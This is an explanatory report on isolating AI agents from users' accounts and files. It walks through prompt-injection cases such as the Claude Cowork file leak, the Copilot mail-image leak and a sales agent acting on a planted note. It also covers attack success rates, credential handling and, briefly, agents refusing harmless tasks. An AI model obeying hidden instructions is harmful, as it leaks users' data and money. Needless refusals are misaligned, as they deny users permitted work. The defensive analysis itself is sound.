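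Even when isolation works, an agent can still cause harm in three main ways. Data the user gave the agent can leave over a permitted network connection. The agent can misuse online accounts it is signed in to. The user can later open, run or rely on a file the agent wrote.

### The Claude Cowork file leak

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview, a security company demonstrated a leak through the first of these routes. At the time, Cowork ran Claude's code in a virtual machine on the customer's computer, and a network filter blocked almost all websites.

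PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a demonstration in which a user connects a folder of confidential property documents to Cowork and uploads a document of the kind people share online. The uploaded document contains instructions that the user can't see. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the folder, Claude follows those instructions and sends the attacker's account a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of social security numbers. Cowork never asks the user to approve sending it.

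During the attack, Claude didn't escape from the virtual machine or gain access to the rest of the user's disk. But the virtual machine couldn't protect the loan estimate, because the user had deliberately made that file available inside it.

The network filter could have stopped the leak, but Anthropic's service was on the list of approved addresses. Any Anthropic customer, including an attacker, can upload files to that service. The filter checked which company would receive the data, but not whose account. Other approved lists can have the same weakness if they include a file-sharing site or another service where strangers can open accounts.

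A stronger model didn't reliably prevent the leak either. PromptArmor's main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a second test, the more resistant Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records after the user gave it a malicious guide to connecting some software. These tests show that the leak was possible but don't measure how often it would happen. PromptArmor sells monitoring for such risks, so it has an interest in publicising these cases.

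According to PromptArmor, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found the weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025. Anthropic advised Cowork users to avoid sharing sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions, but PromptArmor pointed out that the company was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, where many keep such files. PromptArmor also quoted Willison, who thought it unfair to expect non-programmers to recognise a prompt injection.

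*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that, after the demonstration, Anthropic again acknowledged the risk and said it was updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict file access. Restricting file access reduces how much an attacker can steal. To close this route, the network filter would also have to reject uploads to accounts other than the customer's.

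### Actions in online accounts

A second case, from May 2026, involved Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, a separate product with a similar name. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that the agent could email the user's own inbox without approval. Although only the user received these messages, opening one could make the mail program load images from outside websites, and those requests could carry data to an attacker. The data could include links that let anyone download the user's files from OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, without logging in.

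A virtual machine on the user's laptop wouldn't have prevented this, since the mailbox and the files were both on Microsoft's servers.

The agent can misuse an account even when it sends nothing. Reco, a security company, planted a fake internal note in a customer record and asked a sales agent running Anthropic's Fable model to do an unrelated task. The agent had been clearly told to treat such records as data and never follow instructions inside them. It looked up another company's deals anyway, saying it wanted to avoid interfering with an existing sale. This is one example from a vendor's own test, but it shows how an attack can look like ordinary work. The agent used a search function it was allowed to use, and its explanation would have sounded reasonable to a colleague.

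The risk grows when one agent has access to several accounts, especially if a single consent covers all its connectors, as it does on Windows. PromptArmor didn't use connectors in its demonstration but considers them a major risk, because they make it more likely that an agent will handle private data and text from strangers in the same task. A credential broker, which uses a password on the agent's behalf without showing it to the agent, can keep the password from leaking, but the agent can still misuse the account.

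### Files that the user later opens or relies on

In the Copilot leak, too, the data left only when the user opened the agent's message. Similarly, a harmful macro or script in the agent's results does nothing until Maria runs it, and it then runs with her permissions.

A file can also do harm without containing any code. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the agent put an attacker's bank account number in Maria's payment spreadsheet. She copies the file out of the virtual machine, finds no macros in it and pays the invoice from her own browser. The money goes to the attacker even though the agent never had access to her bank.

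Models seem worse at resisting this kind of attack than more obvious ones. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares hidden instructions whose goals are unrelated to the user's task with ones whose goals are close to it. The agents tested called software tools directly rather than clicking on a screen. On one set of tasks, attacks with unrelated goals succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.3% of cases within three attempts. When the goal was close to the user's task but would produce an incorrect result, the rate was 32.4%. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 1.5% and 7.5%. One likely reason is that a slightly wrong version of the requested work looks much like the right one.

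Backups don't help Maria here, because nothing is missing or damaged. She has to compare the account number with one she got from a source she trusts.

### How often do attacks succeed?

Measured success rates for attacks on computer-use agents fell sharply during 2026. In February, VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on graphical tasks, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

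In September, Anthropic published test results for Claude Fable 5.1 in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. The test used Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan that uses the model's responses to improve its attacks. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a graphical interface, and two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded.

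Anthropic ran the test with and without prompt injection probes, which scan incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. The results below are for models using extended reasoning.

| Model | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios with a success, without probes |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
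| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 1.93% | 6 of 14 |

The difference between the first two models is too small to mean much. Fable 5.1's low percentage looks less reassuring when the results are counted by scenario, because a persistent attacker eventually succeeded in two of the 14. Anthropic considers the test harsher than real life, since real attackers usually can't practise on the exact task and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. But the 14 scenarios cover only a small part of what people do with a computer.

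Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in graphical tasks in another test from the same system card. Gray Swan selected 1,804 public-contest attacks that had worked against several models and used them in 37 scenarios. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in graphical tasks, 0.3% in coding and never in other tool use. The Claude models ran without probes. Fable 5.1's overall rate was 1.0%, compared with 9.2% for the best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

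*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models in coding, tool-use and computer-use tasks. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and also concealed it. The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. They could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't.

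Results for browser agents depend heavily on whether the attacker can adapt. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios and suggested that it might have solved the problem. Anthropic's September test used 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which check both incoming text and the agent's proposed actions, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Without those safeguards, 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. But Anthropic had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then reused them on these models.

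*BrowseSafe++* (October 2026) found that attacks on browser agents succeed far more often when attackers can adapt and retry them. It tested seven agents on 1,024 browser tasks. The original attacks succeeded on between 0.49% and 4% of tasks. With up to 64 attempts per task, adapted to each agent, the rate rose to 31% for Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five. In Anthropic's browser test, only 0.28% of attempts against Sonnet 5 had succeeded without safeguards. Part of the gap between 0.28% and 31% arises because *BrowseSafe++* counts a task as lost if any attempt succeeds, while Anthropic's figure is per attempt.

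In the same test, attackers were much more successful at making agents give a false answer than at making them change something in an application. Against Sonnet 5, these attacks succeeded on 41% and 8% of tasks, respectively. Against GPT-5.5, the rates were 81% and 29%. So an agent that resists an instruction to delete Maria's mail might still give her the wrong bank account number.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a newer model, Fable 5.2, in November, so success rates may have changed again. Even a very low rate leaves some risk because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without needing to know which owners use an agent.

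### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple formula shows why isolation is useful even though it doesn't stop these attacks:

expected loss = chance of a harmful action × value within reach

Borah (2026) describes the second factor similarly in *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, writing that the impact when something goes wrong depends on what Claude can read and what it is allowed to do.

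The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that Maria's agent has a 2% chance each year of doing something seriously harmful, and that if it does, it destroys or leaks everything it can reach. Her invoice folder is worth $500 to her, her other files $19,500, her mailbox $25,000 and her other online accounts $5,000.

| Arrangement | Chance per year | Value within reach | Expected loss per year |
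| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Maria's own account | 2% | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Virtual machine with the invoice folder | 2% | $500 | $10 |
| The same virtual machine, signed in to her mailbox | 2% | $25,500 | $510 |

The virtual machine makes the expected loss a hundred times smaller, although the agent is just as easy to mislead. To get the same result under her own account, Maria would need an agent with a 0.02% chance of doing harm. If she signs the agent in to her mailbox, the expected loss rises to about half of what it was under her own account. It might rise further, because anyone can email her a hidden instruction. If that raised the chance of harm to 3%, the expected loss would be $765.

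Isolation can also change the first factor, the chance of an attack. An agent that can't open Maria's mail reads less text from strangers, which lowers that chance. But if she feels safe enough to turn off approval prompts, the chance may go up.

A more careful calculation would estimate the expected loss from each kind of harm separately and add them up, since a false answer and a deleted folder differ in likelihood and cost. Expected loss also doesn't show how large the worst case is. A 2% yearly chance of losing $500 and a 0.02% yearly chance of losing $50,000 both come to $10 a year, but Maria could easily afford to lose $500 and perhaps couldn't afford to lose $50,000.

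### When the damage can be undone

People who favour isolation can argue that even if some attacks succeed, keeping the damage limited and reversible is well worth it. If an agent wrecks a virtual machine, Maria goes back to a snapshot and loses an hour's work. If restoring the invoice folder costs her $20 of her time instead of $500, the expected loss from deletion falls from $10 to 40 cents a year. Isolation limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks, and it doesn't require the model to detect either.

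This argument is sound for deleted or damaged files, but it fails when the harm happens somewhere Maria doesn't control. She can't rely on getting an email back once it has reached someone else's inbox. A bank can sometimes recover a payment, depending on the bank and whether the money is still there. She can change a leaked password or cancel a leaked login token, but she can't make her medical history private again after a stranger has read it.

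Whether deleted online data can be recovered depends on the provider. PocketOS got its database back only because its provider, Railway, had kept other backups.

Maria also has to notice that something went wrong before she knows to restore a snapshot. In the Cowork demonstration, the original loan estimate stayed in its folder, so the user had no missing file to notice. Restoring a snapshot wouldn't have retrieved the attacker's copy, and it might have erased records inside the virtual machine that showed what had happened.

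Anthropic's advice to keep computer use away from sensitive apps, legal documents and contracts partly reflects this difference. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse. Any such action it does take is still just as hard to undo.

Maria can let the agent sort invoices and prepare a list of payments in a virtual machine without access to her mailbox or bank. If she checks the account numbers against her own records and makes the payments herself, a misled agent can waste her time but can't send money from her account.

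## What can the agent no longer do without the user's logins?

An agent without access to Maria's mailbox can't fetch the invoices she wants it to sort, so she has to download them into its folder first. How much this matters depends on the job and on which access the agent has lost.

### Five kinds of lost access

The biggest loss is usually access to online accounts. Maria's browser keeps her logins in its profile. An agent in a separate account, an agent workspace or a virtual machine starts with a different profile, so it is signed out everywhere. An agent running under Maria's own account can also be signed out if it uses a separate browser. The browser in ChatGPT's desktop app, like the one in Claude's, keeps its logins separate from Chrome's, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

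Restoring the agent's access to personal files is easier, because Maria can share a folder or copy files across. But a copy can go out of date. If she copies her order spreadsheet into a virtual machine on Monday and corrects the original on Tuesday, the agent will check Wednesday's invoices against the old figures. Sharing a folder also doesn't help with documents she keeps only in an online service such as Google Docs, because the agent needs a login to open them.

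The agent may also lose access to some programs. Under a separate account on the same computer, it usually can't run a program that Maria installed only for herself. Some programs tie their licence to a personal login. A virtual machine starts without any of her programs, and a second copy may need a second licence. If nobody sells her accounting package any more, she may not be able to install it there.

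Some services check which device a person is using, for example with a passkey, a cryptographic key that can replace a password. OpenAI explains that a passkey for one of its accounts is stored on the user's device or on a separate security key, and is protected by a fingerprint, face scan, PIN or touch. *ChatGPT Atlas Passkeys Support* (Delitz, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Atlas browser binds new passkeys to the local browser profile by default but can also save them in Apple's iCloud Keychain, which copies them to a person's other devices. Even on the same laptop, a separate account normally can't use a passkey bound to Maria's profile. She can sign in on another computer by scanning a QR code with her phone, but the phone normally has to be near that computer, which rules out a machine in a data centre.

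Some companies similarly accept connections only from the office network or from computers that hold a company certificate, a file that proves who a person or machine is. An agent in a separate account or an agent workspace uses the laptop's network connection, so if the laptop is on the office network, the agent usually is too. It still can't use a certificate issued to Maria personally. A virtual machine on the laptop can often reach the office network through the laptop, but it doesn't have the laptop's certificates. A rented computer has neither office network access nor a company certificate unless the company sets them up.

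Finally, the agent loses the settings and history that have built up on Maria's computer. Her browser remembers the address of a supplier's website, and her spreadsheet program lists the files she opened yesterday. Agents are starting to use such records. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes Computer History, an optional feature that helps ChatGPT recall earlier work in the apps and websites the user has chosen to include. Maria could ask it to find the planning document she was working on the day before. A new virtual machine would have no earlier work for it to recall. In the SideKernel survey, having to set up tools, settings and logins again was one of the two most common complaints about isolation.

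Websites also show fewer unfamiliar-login warnings and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs) on a computer they recognise. Manus, a Meta-owned company that makes a browsing agent, gives this as a reason to run its agent in the user's own browser.

### One task in four arrangements

Suppose Maria has a Windows laptop and asks an agent to read this month's supplier invoices in her webmail, compare them with a spreadsheet in her Documents folder, correct a wrong quantity in a supplier's online portal, and email a summary to her accountant from her address. If the agent runs under her Windows account, it can use her everyday browser, where she is already signed in to her mail and the portal.

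| Step | Maria's own account | Separate account | Agent workspace | Virtual machine or cloud computer |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Read the invoices in her mail | At once | After a grant: a mail login | After a grant: a mail login | After a grant: a mail login |
| Compare them with the spreadsheet | At once | After a grant: permission for the file | After a grant: consent to the six personal folders, or a shared folder | After a grant: a copy or a shared folder |
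| Correct the entry in a portal that uses a password | At once | After a grant: a portal login | After a grant: a portal login | After a grant: a portal login, perhaps with extra checks |
| Correct the entry in a portal that accepts only a passkey bound to her browser profile | At once | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
| Send the summary from her address | At once | After a grant: the same mail login | After a grant: the same mail login | After a grant: the same mail login |

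"At once" doesn't account for approval prompts from the agent's own software. It also assumes that Maria is still signed in to the portal. If she isn't, she may have to unlock the passkey with her fingerprint. "Not at all" would change to "after a grant" if the portal's settings changed to let her register a second passkey or add another user.

The three isolated arrangements are almost equally inconvenient for this job. They differ mainly in how the agent gets the spreadsheet. The other three steps depend on service logins, which Maria has to supply wherever the agent runs. The missing logins therefore give her little reason to choose a separate account over a virtual machine, which isolates the agent more strongly.

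The steps also depend on each other, so one missing login at the start can stop the whole job. Without the mail login, the agent has no invoices to compare with the spreadsheet. But if Maria downloads the invoices herself, the agent can do the comparison, which is probably the most tedious part, and list what needs correcting. She then has to make one change in the portal and send one email.

According to Notebookcheck, a login in OpenAI's cloud browser stays active for later tasks only until it expires, so Maria might have to sign in again for each month's invoices. Websites may also ask for a code sent to her phone. Manus' guide to its hosted browser, *Cloud Browser*, explains that the agent then stops and notifies the user, who takes over the browser, enters the code and hands control back. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a similar handover and warns that the agent sometimes can't pick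 up where it left off.

Manus is inconsistent about what a hosted agent can do. In one article, it claims that paid subscriptions, company systems and sites that require a login are not "reachable from the cloud". Yet in its guide, it encourages users to sign the hosted browser in to Gmail, LinkedIn, Salesforce and the Financial Times. A hosted agent can use most such sites once the user grants it access, except for services that also check the device or the network.

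### How often do real tasks need a login?

No one seems to have directly measured how many of the tasks people give to agents need the person's own login. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for agents, found little evidence even on which environments agents work in.

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest substitute for data on which tasks need a login. Researchers from Harvard and the AI company Perplexity studied the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser between July and October 2025. They randomly sampled 100,000 of the agent's users and classified every request in which it controlled the browser or acted in another application. They recorded the website and the type of task, but not whether the task needed a login.

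As a rough estimate, about 35% of requests involved sites where people can do little without an account: Google Docs and its sister programs (12.0%), email services (11.2%), LinkedIn (9.4%) and messaging services (2.5%). Another 12.7% involved YouTube, Amazon and Google Maps, where much works without one. The rest are harder to sort because the sites either mix public and private pages or are too small to appear in the list of the 16 most common sites or groups of sites, which covered 64% of requests.

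Perhaps a third or more of the requests needed a login, but this is a guess based on the names of the sites, and some sites require a login only for certain content. For example, anyone with the right link can open some Google documents, while a private YouTube playlist requires an account.

People often ask for work that needs no login. Among requests about flights, 93% involved searching and 9.5% involved booking. For hotels and other lodging, the figures were 93% and 5.5%. An agent without Maria's accounts could therefore do most of what these users wanted from a travel site. But managing accounts made up 7.4% of all requests, and most of that work is impossible without a login. Registering or logging in was part of 2.3% of requests.

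The study probably overstates how often people would ask an isolated agent to do such tasks. Comet runs in a browser on the user's own computer, where they may already be signed in to many sites, which gave them good reason to use it for their mail and documents. Someone whose agent runs in a virtual machine might not bother to ask for that kind of work.

Other features of the study, however, may make it understate the need for logins. It left out business customers, who are more likely to use internal company systems. The agent also worked on only one website at a time, so a job like Maria's, which moves between her mail, a spreadsheet and a portal, would hardly appear in the data. Even if only a third of single requests need a login, a larger share of multi-step jobs probably need at least one.

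Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, don't settle the question either, because their designers choose how many tasks involve a login. *WebHarbor* (2026) points out that tests on live websites rarely include signed-in work, and lists two common ones, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, as never requiring a login. Of *WebHarbor*'s own 3,518 tasks, which use working copies of 153 websites, 1,117 (31.8%) require a login. That share is close to the estimate from the Comet data, but this may be a coincidence, because volunteers and a language model wrote many of the tasks specifically to address the shortage of signed-in tasks.

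In other benchmarks, such as *WebArena-Pro* (2026), each task starts in a browser already signed in as an invented person, with documents, messages and calendar events in place. This resembles an agent running under Maria's own account, so a high score doesn't show what the same agent could do for her from an empty virtual machine.

### Do websites block hosted agents more often?

A hosted agent can have trouble using a website even when it has the right password, because its traffic comes from a data centre. Some websites treat these addresses as suspicious because automated programs often use them. Manus says its hosted browser may face more CAPTCHAs and login checks for this reason, and that some services may flag it as automated. For banking and other sensitive sites, the company recommends letting the agent work in the user's own browser. The warning is credible because it concerns a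 weakness in Manus's own default product, but Manus gives no figures.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work’s cloud browser allowlisting* explains how website owners can let its hosted browser through the filters of Cloudflare and Akamai, which screen traffic for many websites. The browser signs its requests so that the filters can recognise it, which makes it easier for a site to admit or refuse the agent.

In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited 10,000 popular websites from data-centre addresses, using four set-ups of ordinary automated browsers rather than AI agents. Between 7% and 15% of visits ended in a block, depending on the set-up, and the researchers attributed 82% of the blocks to bot detection. They had no comparison group of people browsing normally, so we can't tell from the study how many of these visits would have succeeded from Maria's home.

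In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested seven agents on a website they built with pages for booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. They turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots. The five agents that ran on the researchers' own computers all finished the tasks. Of the two hosted agents, ChatGPT Agent finished, but Cloudflare fully blocked Manus.

Manus was probably blocked because it identifies itself to Cloudflare, which lists it as a known bot. The result suggests that, at least with these free controls, running in a data centre doesn't by itself get an agent blocked, and that whether the agent identifies itself may matter more. One test site and two hosted agents are too few to estimate how often agents get blocked, and Cloudflare's paid products may be stricter.

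Websites can also detect an agent in Maria's own browser by how it behaves. In a study by Wang and colleagues, all seven agents moved the pointer straight to where they clicked, without the path that a hand leaves. A program trained on typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from 56 students almost perfectly. It did noticeably worse on a kind of task it hadn't seen in training, unless it also had technical details about the browser.

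A site's owner may object to an agent even if the filters let it in. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, which runs on the user's computer, didn't identify itself as an agent. So using Maria's computer and login doesn't guarantee that a website will accept the agent.

Tests on live websites show that blocking can be a serious obstacle, although they don't separate hosted agents from local ones. In *WebHarbor*'s experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, though none required a login. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, such as making purchases and applying for jobs, on 144 live sites. Each model used a browser with a fresh profile in an isolated container, much as a newly isolated agent would. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the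 tasks.

That figure doesn't show how much isolation limits an agent. Zhang and colleagues found that anti-bot and verification systems frequently stopped the agents, but some agents also refused harmless tasks or gave up just before the final click. They didn't repeat the tasks in a browser that a real person had used for years, and newer models would probably do better.

The tests also leave out some of the hardest cases. Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks that required a phone code or a government ID check. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) dropped 12 tasks because their websites blocked automated access or didn't load. These exclusions make sense for comparing models, but the remaining tasks are easier than those a hosted agent would face if Maria gave it all her paperwork.

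Hosted agents probably face more checks than local ones, though the main evidence is a statement from a company that runs a hosted agent. How many more is unknown. To find out, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same signed-in tasks, once from a data centre and once from the user's own browser.

### Work that loses little

The agent can do much useful work without Maria's logins. OpenAI's cloud browser for ChatGPT at first worked only on public pages and stopped if a site asked for a login or a payment, though OpenAI later added a way to sign in. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes tasks the first version could do, such as checking whether a restaurant has a free table, finding a product in stock nearby, looking for flights and asking businesses for quotes through public forms.

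The agent can still do most research on public websites without Maria's logins. It may miss articles and databases that she pays for, but she can open the few paid articles herself. A hosted agent may still run into a CAPTCHA on a public page.

The agent can still convert files without the user's logins. If Maria wants to turn 200 scanned invoices into a spreadsheet, the agent needs copies of the scans and a suitable program. She loses only the time it takes to copy the folder and install the program.

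For software testing, an empty machine is often an advantage. A program may work on its developer's computer only because of a setting or file that other people don't have, and a clean virtual machine exposes the problem. Testing a website's private pages requires a login, but it doesn't have to belong to a real person. The tests in *WebArena-Pro* use invented people with invented data, and the 1,117 tasks in *WebHarbor* that require a login don't need a real user's. A company can also create test accounts on its own site.

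A separate session also lets Maria keep working, because the agent has its own pointer and keyboard focus. With a hosted agent, she can turn her computer off, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* notes of ChatGPT's cloud browser. For a long job on public pages, this may be more useful to Maria than her saved logins. It helps less with the supplier portal, where an overnight request for a phone code would leave the agent waiting until she woke up.

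## How can an isolated agent be given access without handing over passwords?

Suppose Maria keeps the invoice agent in a virtual machine but wants it to read her mail, make corrections in the supplier's portal and write to her accountant. If she typed her passwords into the prompt, they would become part of the conversation, and a hidden instruction in an invoice could make the agent send them to a stranger.

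Five methods give an isolated agent access without handing over the user's passwords. The user can sign in to the service in the agent's browser, or copy a signed-in browser session into it. A credential broker can fill in the password for the agent. The service can issue a token with limited permissions. Or the agent can have its own account at the service.

### Hidden passwords and signed-in sessions

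Once Maria has signed in, a website identifies her by a session token, usually stored in a cookie (a small record her browser sends with each request), so she rarely has to enter her password again. Nobody can trick an agent into revealing a password it has never seen. This matters because a thief with the password can often sign in from anywhere until Maria changes it, and can try it on her other accounts.

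Once signed in, though, the agent has the same powers no matter who typed the password. In Maria's mailbox, it can read, send and delete messages. It can also click "Forgot password" on another website and open the reset link sent to her email, so access to her mail can also give it access to accounts she never meant to share.

In most cases, only the service can reduce these powers. Some services require the password again before a sensitive change, such as replacing the recovery address, so an agent without the password can't make that change. Others offer narrower access, such as permission to read messages but not send them. If a service does neither, a signed-in agent can do everything Maria can.

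The password manager company 1Password argues that companies should check authority "every time a credential or secret is used", as quoted in ITPro's *AI agents are creating new identity security risks*. That works well for a program that sends a token with each request, because software can check every request. On an ordinary website, the agent uses the password once, so the check covers only the sign-in, not the clicks that follow.

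| Method | What the agent can see | What it can do once connected | How Maria ends the access | Name in the service's records |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Maria signs in by hand | The signed-in pages | Everything her account allows | Signs out in the agent's browser | Maria's |
| Copied session | The signed-in pages, and perhaps the session token | Everything her session allows | Ends that session at the service | Maria's |
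| Credential broker | The signed-in pages, or the replies to its requests | Everything the login or token allows | Signs out and withdraws the broker's permission | Usually Maria's |
| Limited token (OAuth) | The data that the token covers, and perhaps the token | Only what the token's permissions allow | Removes the app from her account | Maria's, often with the app's |
| The agent's own account | Whatever others share with that account, and perhaps its password | Only what the account's role allows | Disables the account | The agent's |

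### Signing in by hand

The handover that Manus and OpenAI use for phone codes also covers passwords:

1. The agent reaches a sign-in page, stops and asks Maria to take over.
2. Maria operates the hosted browser from her own screen and types her password, along with any code the website sends to her phone.
3. The website leaves a session token in the hosted browser.
4. Maria hands back control, and the agent carries on in the signed-in pages.

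When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it didn't collect or store what users typed during a takeover. Maria still has to trust OpenAI with the password, because her keystrokes go to a browser on its servers. She should also check the page's address before typing, because a misled agent could have opened an imitation sign-in page, and its request for her to take over would look the same as a genuine one.

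In a virtual machine on her own laptop, Maria has to pause the agent herself so that it doesn't take screenshots while she signs in. If the agent has already installed a harmful program there, that program may record her keystrokes. It's safer to sign in on a fresh copy of the virtual machine, before the agent has read anything from strangers.

Closing the window usually doesn't end the session. At launch, OpenAI offered a setting that deleted the hosted browser's data and signed it out of every website at once. Maria should use a similar setting after each job, or the agent may still be signed in to her mailbox when she gives it an unrelated task next week.

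This method needs no extra software and works on most websites that accept a password, but Maria has to be there for every sign-in. 1Password, which sells an alternative, calls the method "slow and tedious", and people who sign in to several sites for each job would probably agree.

### Copying a signed-in session

Maria can also sign in on her own computer and move the result:

1. She signs in to the supplier's portal in her own browser.
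2. A tool exports the portal's cookies and any other sign-in data that the site has stored there.
3. She loads this data into the agent's browser.
4. The portal receives a valid session token and opens her account without asking for a password.

Playwright, a Microsoft tool for controlling browsers, can save this data to a file and load it later. Anyone who gets hold of the file can use the account until the session ends, and usually won't need the code from Maria's phone, because she has already entered it.

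Copying Maria's signed-in session can sometimes get an isolated agent into a portal that accepts only a passkey bound to her browser profile. The portal may check the passkey only at sign-in, which Maria has already completed.

Criminals also steal cookies to get into accounts without a password, so websites try to stop copied sessions from working. Google's Chrome has a defence called Device Bound Session Credentials. A website that uses it ties the session to a secret key on the user's computer and regularly requires the browser to prove that it has the key. The agent's browser can't do this, so the copied session soon stops working. Other sites may detect that the session has moved to a data centre and ask for the password again.

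Maria should copy only the browser data for the portal, because a copy of her whole browser profile would include her mail and her bank. It's better still to create a new browser profile, sign in to the portal there and copy that session. If she copies her everyday session instead, her actions will be hard to distinguish from the agent's on the portal, and ending the agent's access may sign her out as well.

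### Using a credential broker

1Password announced 1Password for Agents, a credential broker for personal AI agents, in October 2026. A sign-in runs as follows:

1. The agent reaches a sign-in page and asks to use a login from Maria's vault, the encrypted store where 1Password keeps her passwords.
2. 1Password asks Maria to approve the request.
3. If she does, 1Password fills in the login on the website directly.
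4. The agent continues in the signed-in session without having had access to the password.

In October 2025, 1Password offered early access to a feature that fills in passwords for agents using Browserbase's cloud browsers, according to Business Wire. In July 2026, it launched a version for Claude in the browser, which also fills in one-time codes. *1Password launches Claude browser login for AI agents* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that neither the password nor the code reaches the model, its memory or Anthropic's systems.

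The October announcement covers more agents, though several integrations weren't ready. Those with Meta's Muse and Grok Bot were due to roll out within days, and those with ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet were "coming soon".

A broker has some advantages over signing in by hand. Maria only has to approve a request, which she may be able to do from her phone. Password managers also normally compare a page's address with the one saved with the login, so a fake copy of the supplier's portal shouldn't receive her password.

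The password sits briefly in the page's form before the browser sends it, and an agent could read it there. Many sites have a button that displays the typed password, and some agents can read a form's contents directly. The broker therefore has to keep the agent away from the page until the sign-in is complete. The assurances that the password stays hidden come from 1Password and its partners, so it would be useful to test independently whether the agent can see the password during sign-in.

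Approval is also a limited safeguard, because Maria approves the use of a login, not each thing the agent does with it afterwards. If a hidden instruction has already misled the agent, its request to sign in to the supplier's portal may still look reasonable to her. If she gets many such requests, she may pay less attention to them, as Claude Code's users did.

Withdrawing the agent's permission in 1Password after the job stops it from signing in again but may not close a session that's already open, so Maria also has to sign out on the website.

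### Adding a token outside the agent's view

For a program that connects to a service directly instead of through its website, a broker can add the secret to each request:

1. Maria stores the token in a broker that runs outside the virtual machine.
2. The agent sends the broker a request without the token.
3. The broker checks where the request is going, adds the token and sends it on.
4. The service replies, and the broker passes the reply back to the agent.

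SideKernel does this for Claude Code's requests to its model. SecurityBrief reports that the companies Runlayer and Natoma are working with 1Password to supply credentials to agent sessions.

Such a broker can limit an agent even if the service doesn't. At PocketOS, for example, a broker could have allowed requests about web addresses and refused any request to delete a storage volume, although the token allowed both. This would have worked only if the agent had no other copy of the token.

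This is much harder for an agent that clicks through a website. The same "Save" button may correct a quantity or change a bank account number, and the broker would have to interpret each website's requests to tell the difference.

### Asking the service for a limited token

OAuth is a standard way for people to let a program use part of an online account without giving it their password. Many connectors use it. If Maria connects the agent to her mail this way, the steps are:

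1. The agent's software sends Maria's own browser to the mail provider's sign-in page, along with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. Maria signs in there, reads the list and approves or refuses it.
3. The provider returns a one-time code, which the agent's software exchanges for an access token.
4. The software sends the token with each request, and the provider checks that the token's permissions cover it.

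Maria signs in on her own computer, so she can use her passkey, and the virtual machine never holds her browser session. How much this protects her depends on the permissions. Google offers several for Gmail, including these:

| Permission | What a program can do |
| :- | :- |
| `gmail.readonly` | Read all messages, but not change or send any |
| `gmail.send` | Send messages, but not read any |
| `gmail.modify` | Read, send and label messages and move them to the Trash, but not delete them permanently at once |

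An agent with `gmail.readonly` can collect the invoices but can't delete Maria's inbox. With `gmail.modify`, an agent that made the same mistake as Yue's could still move the whole inbox to the Trash, but the owner would normally have 30 days to recover the messages.

These permissions are still broad. The read-only one covers every message in Maria's mailbox, including any password reset links that arrive while the agent is connected. If she also grants `gmail.send` so the agent can email her accountant, a misled agent can email her tax return to a stranger. She could leave that permission out and send the summary herself.

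OAuth also doesn't work everywhere. The token is for the provider's programming interface, not its website, so the agent has to use a connector for that step instead of clicking. A small supplier's portal may have no such interface, and then Maria has to use one of the methods that give the agent a full session.

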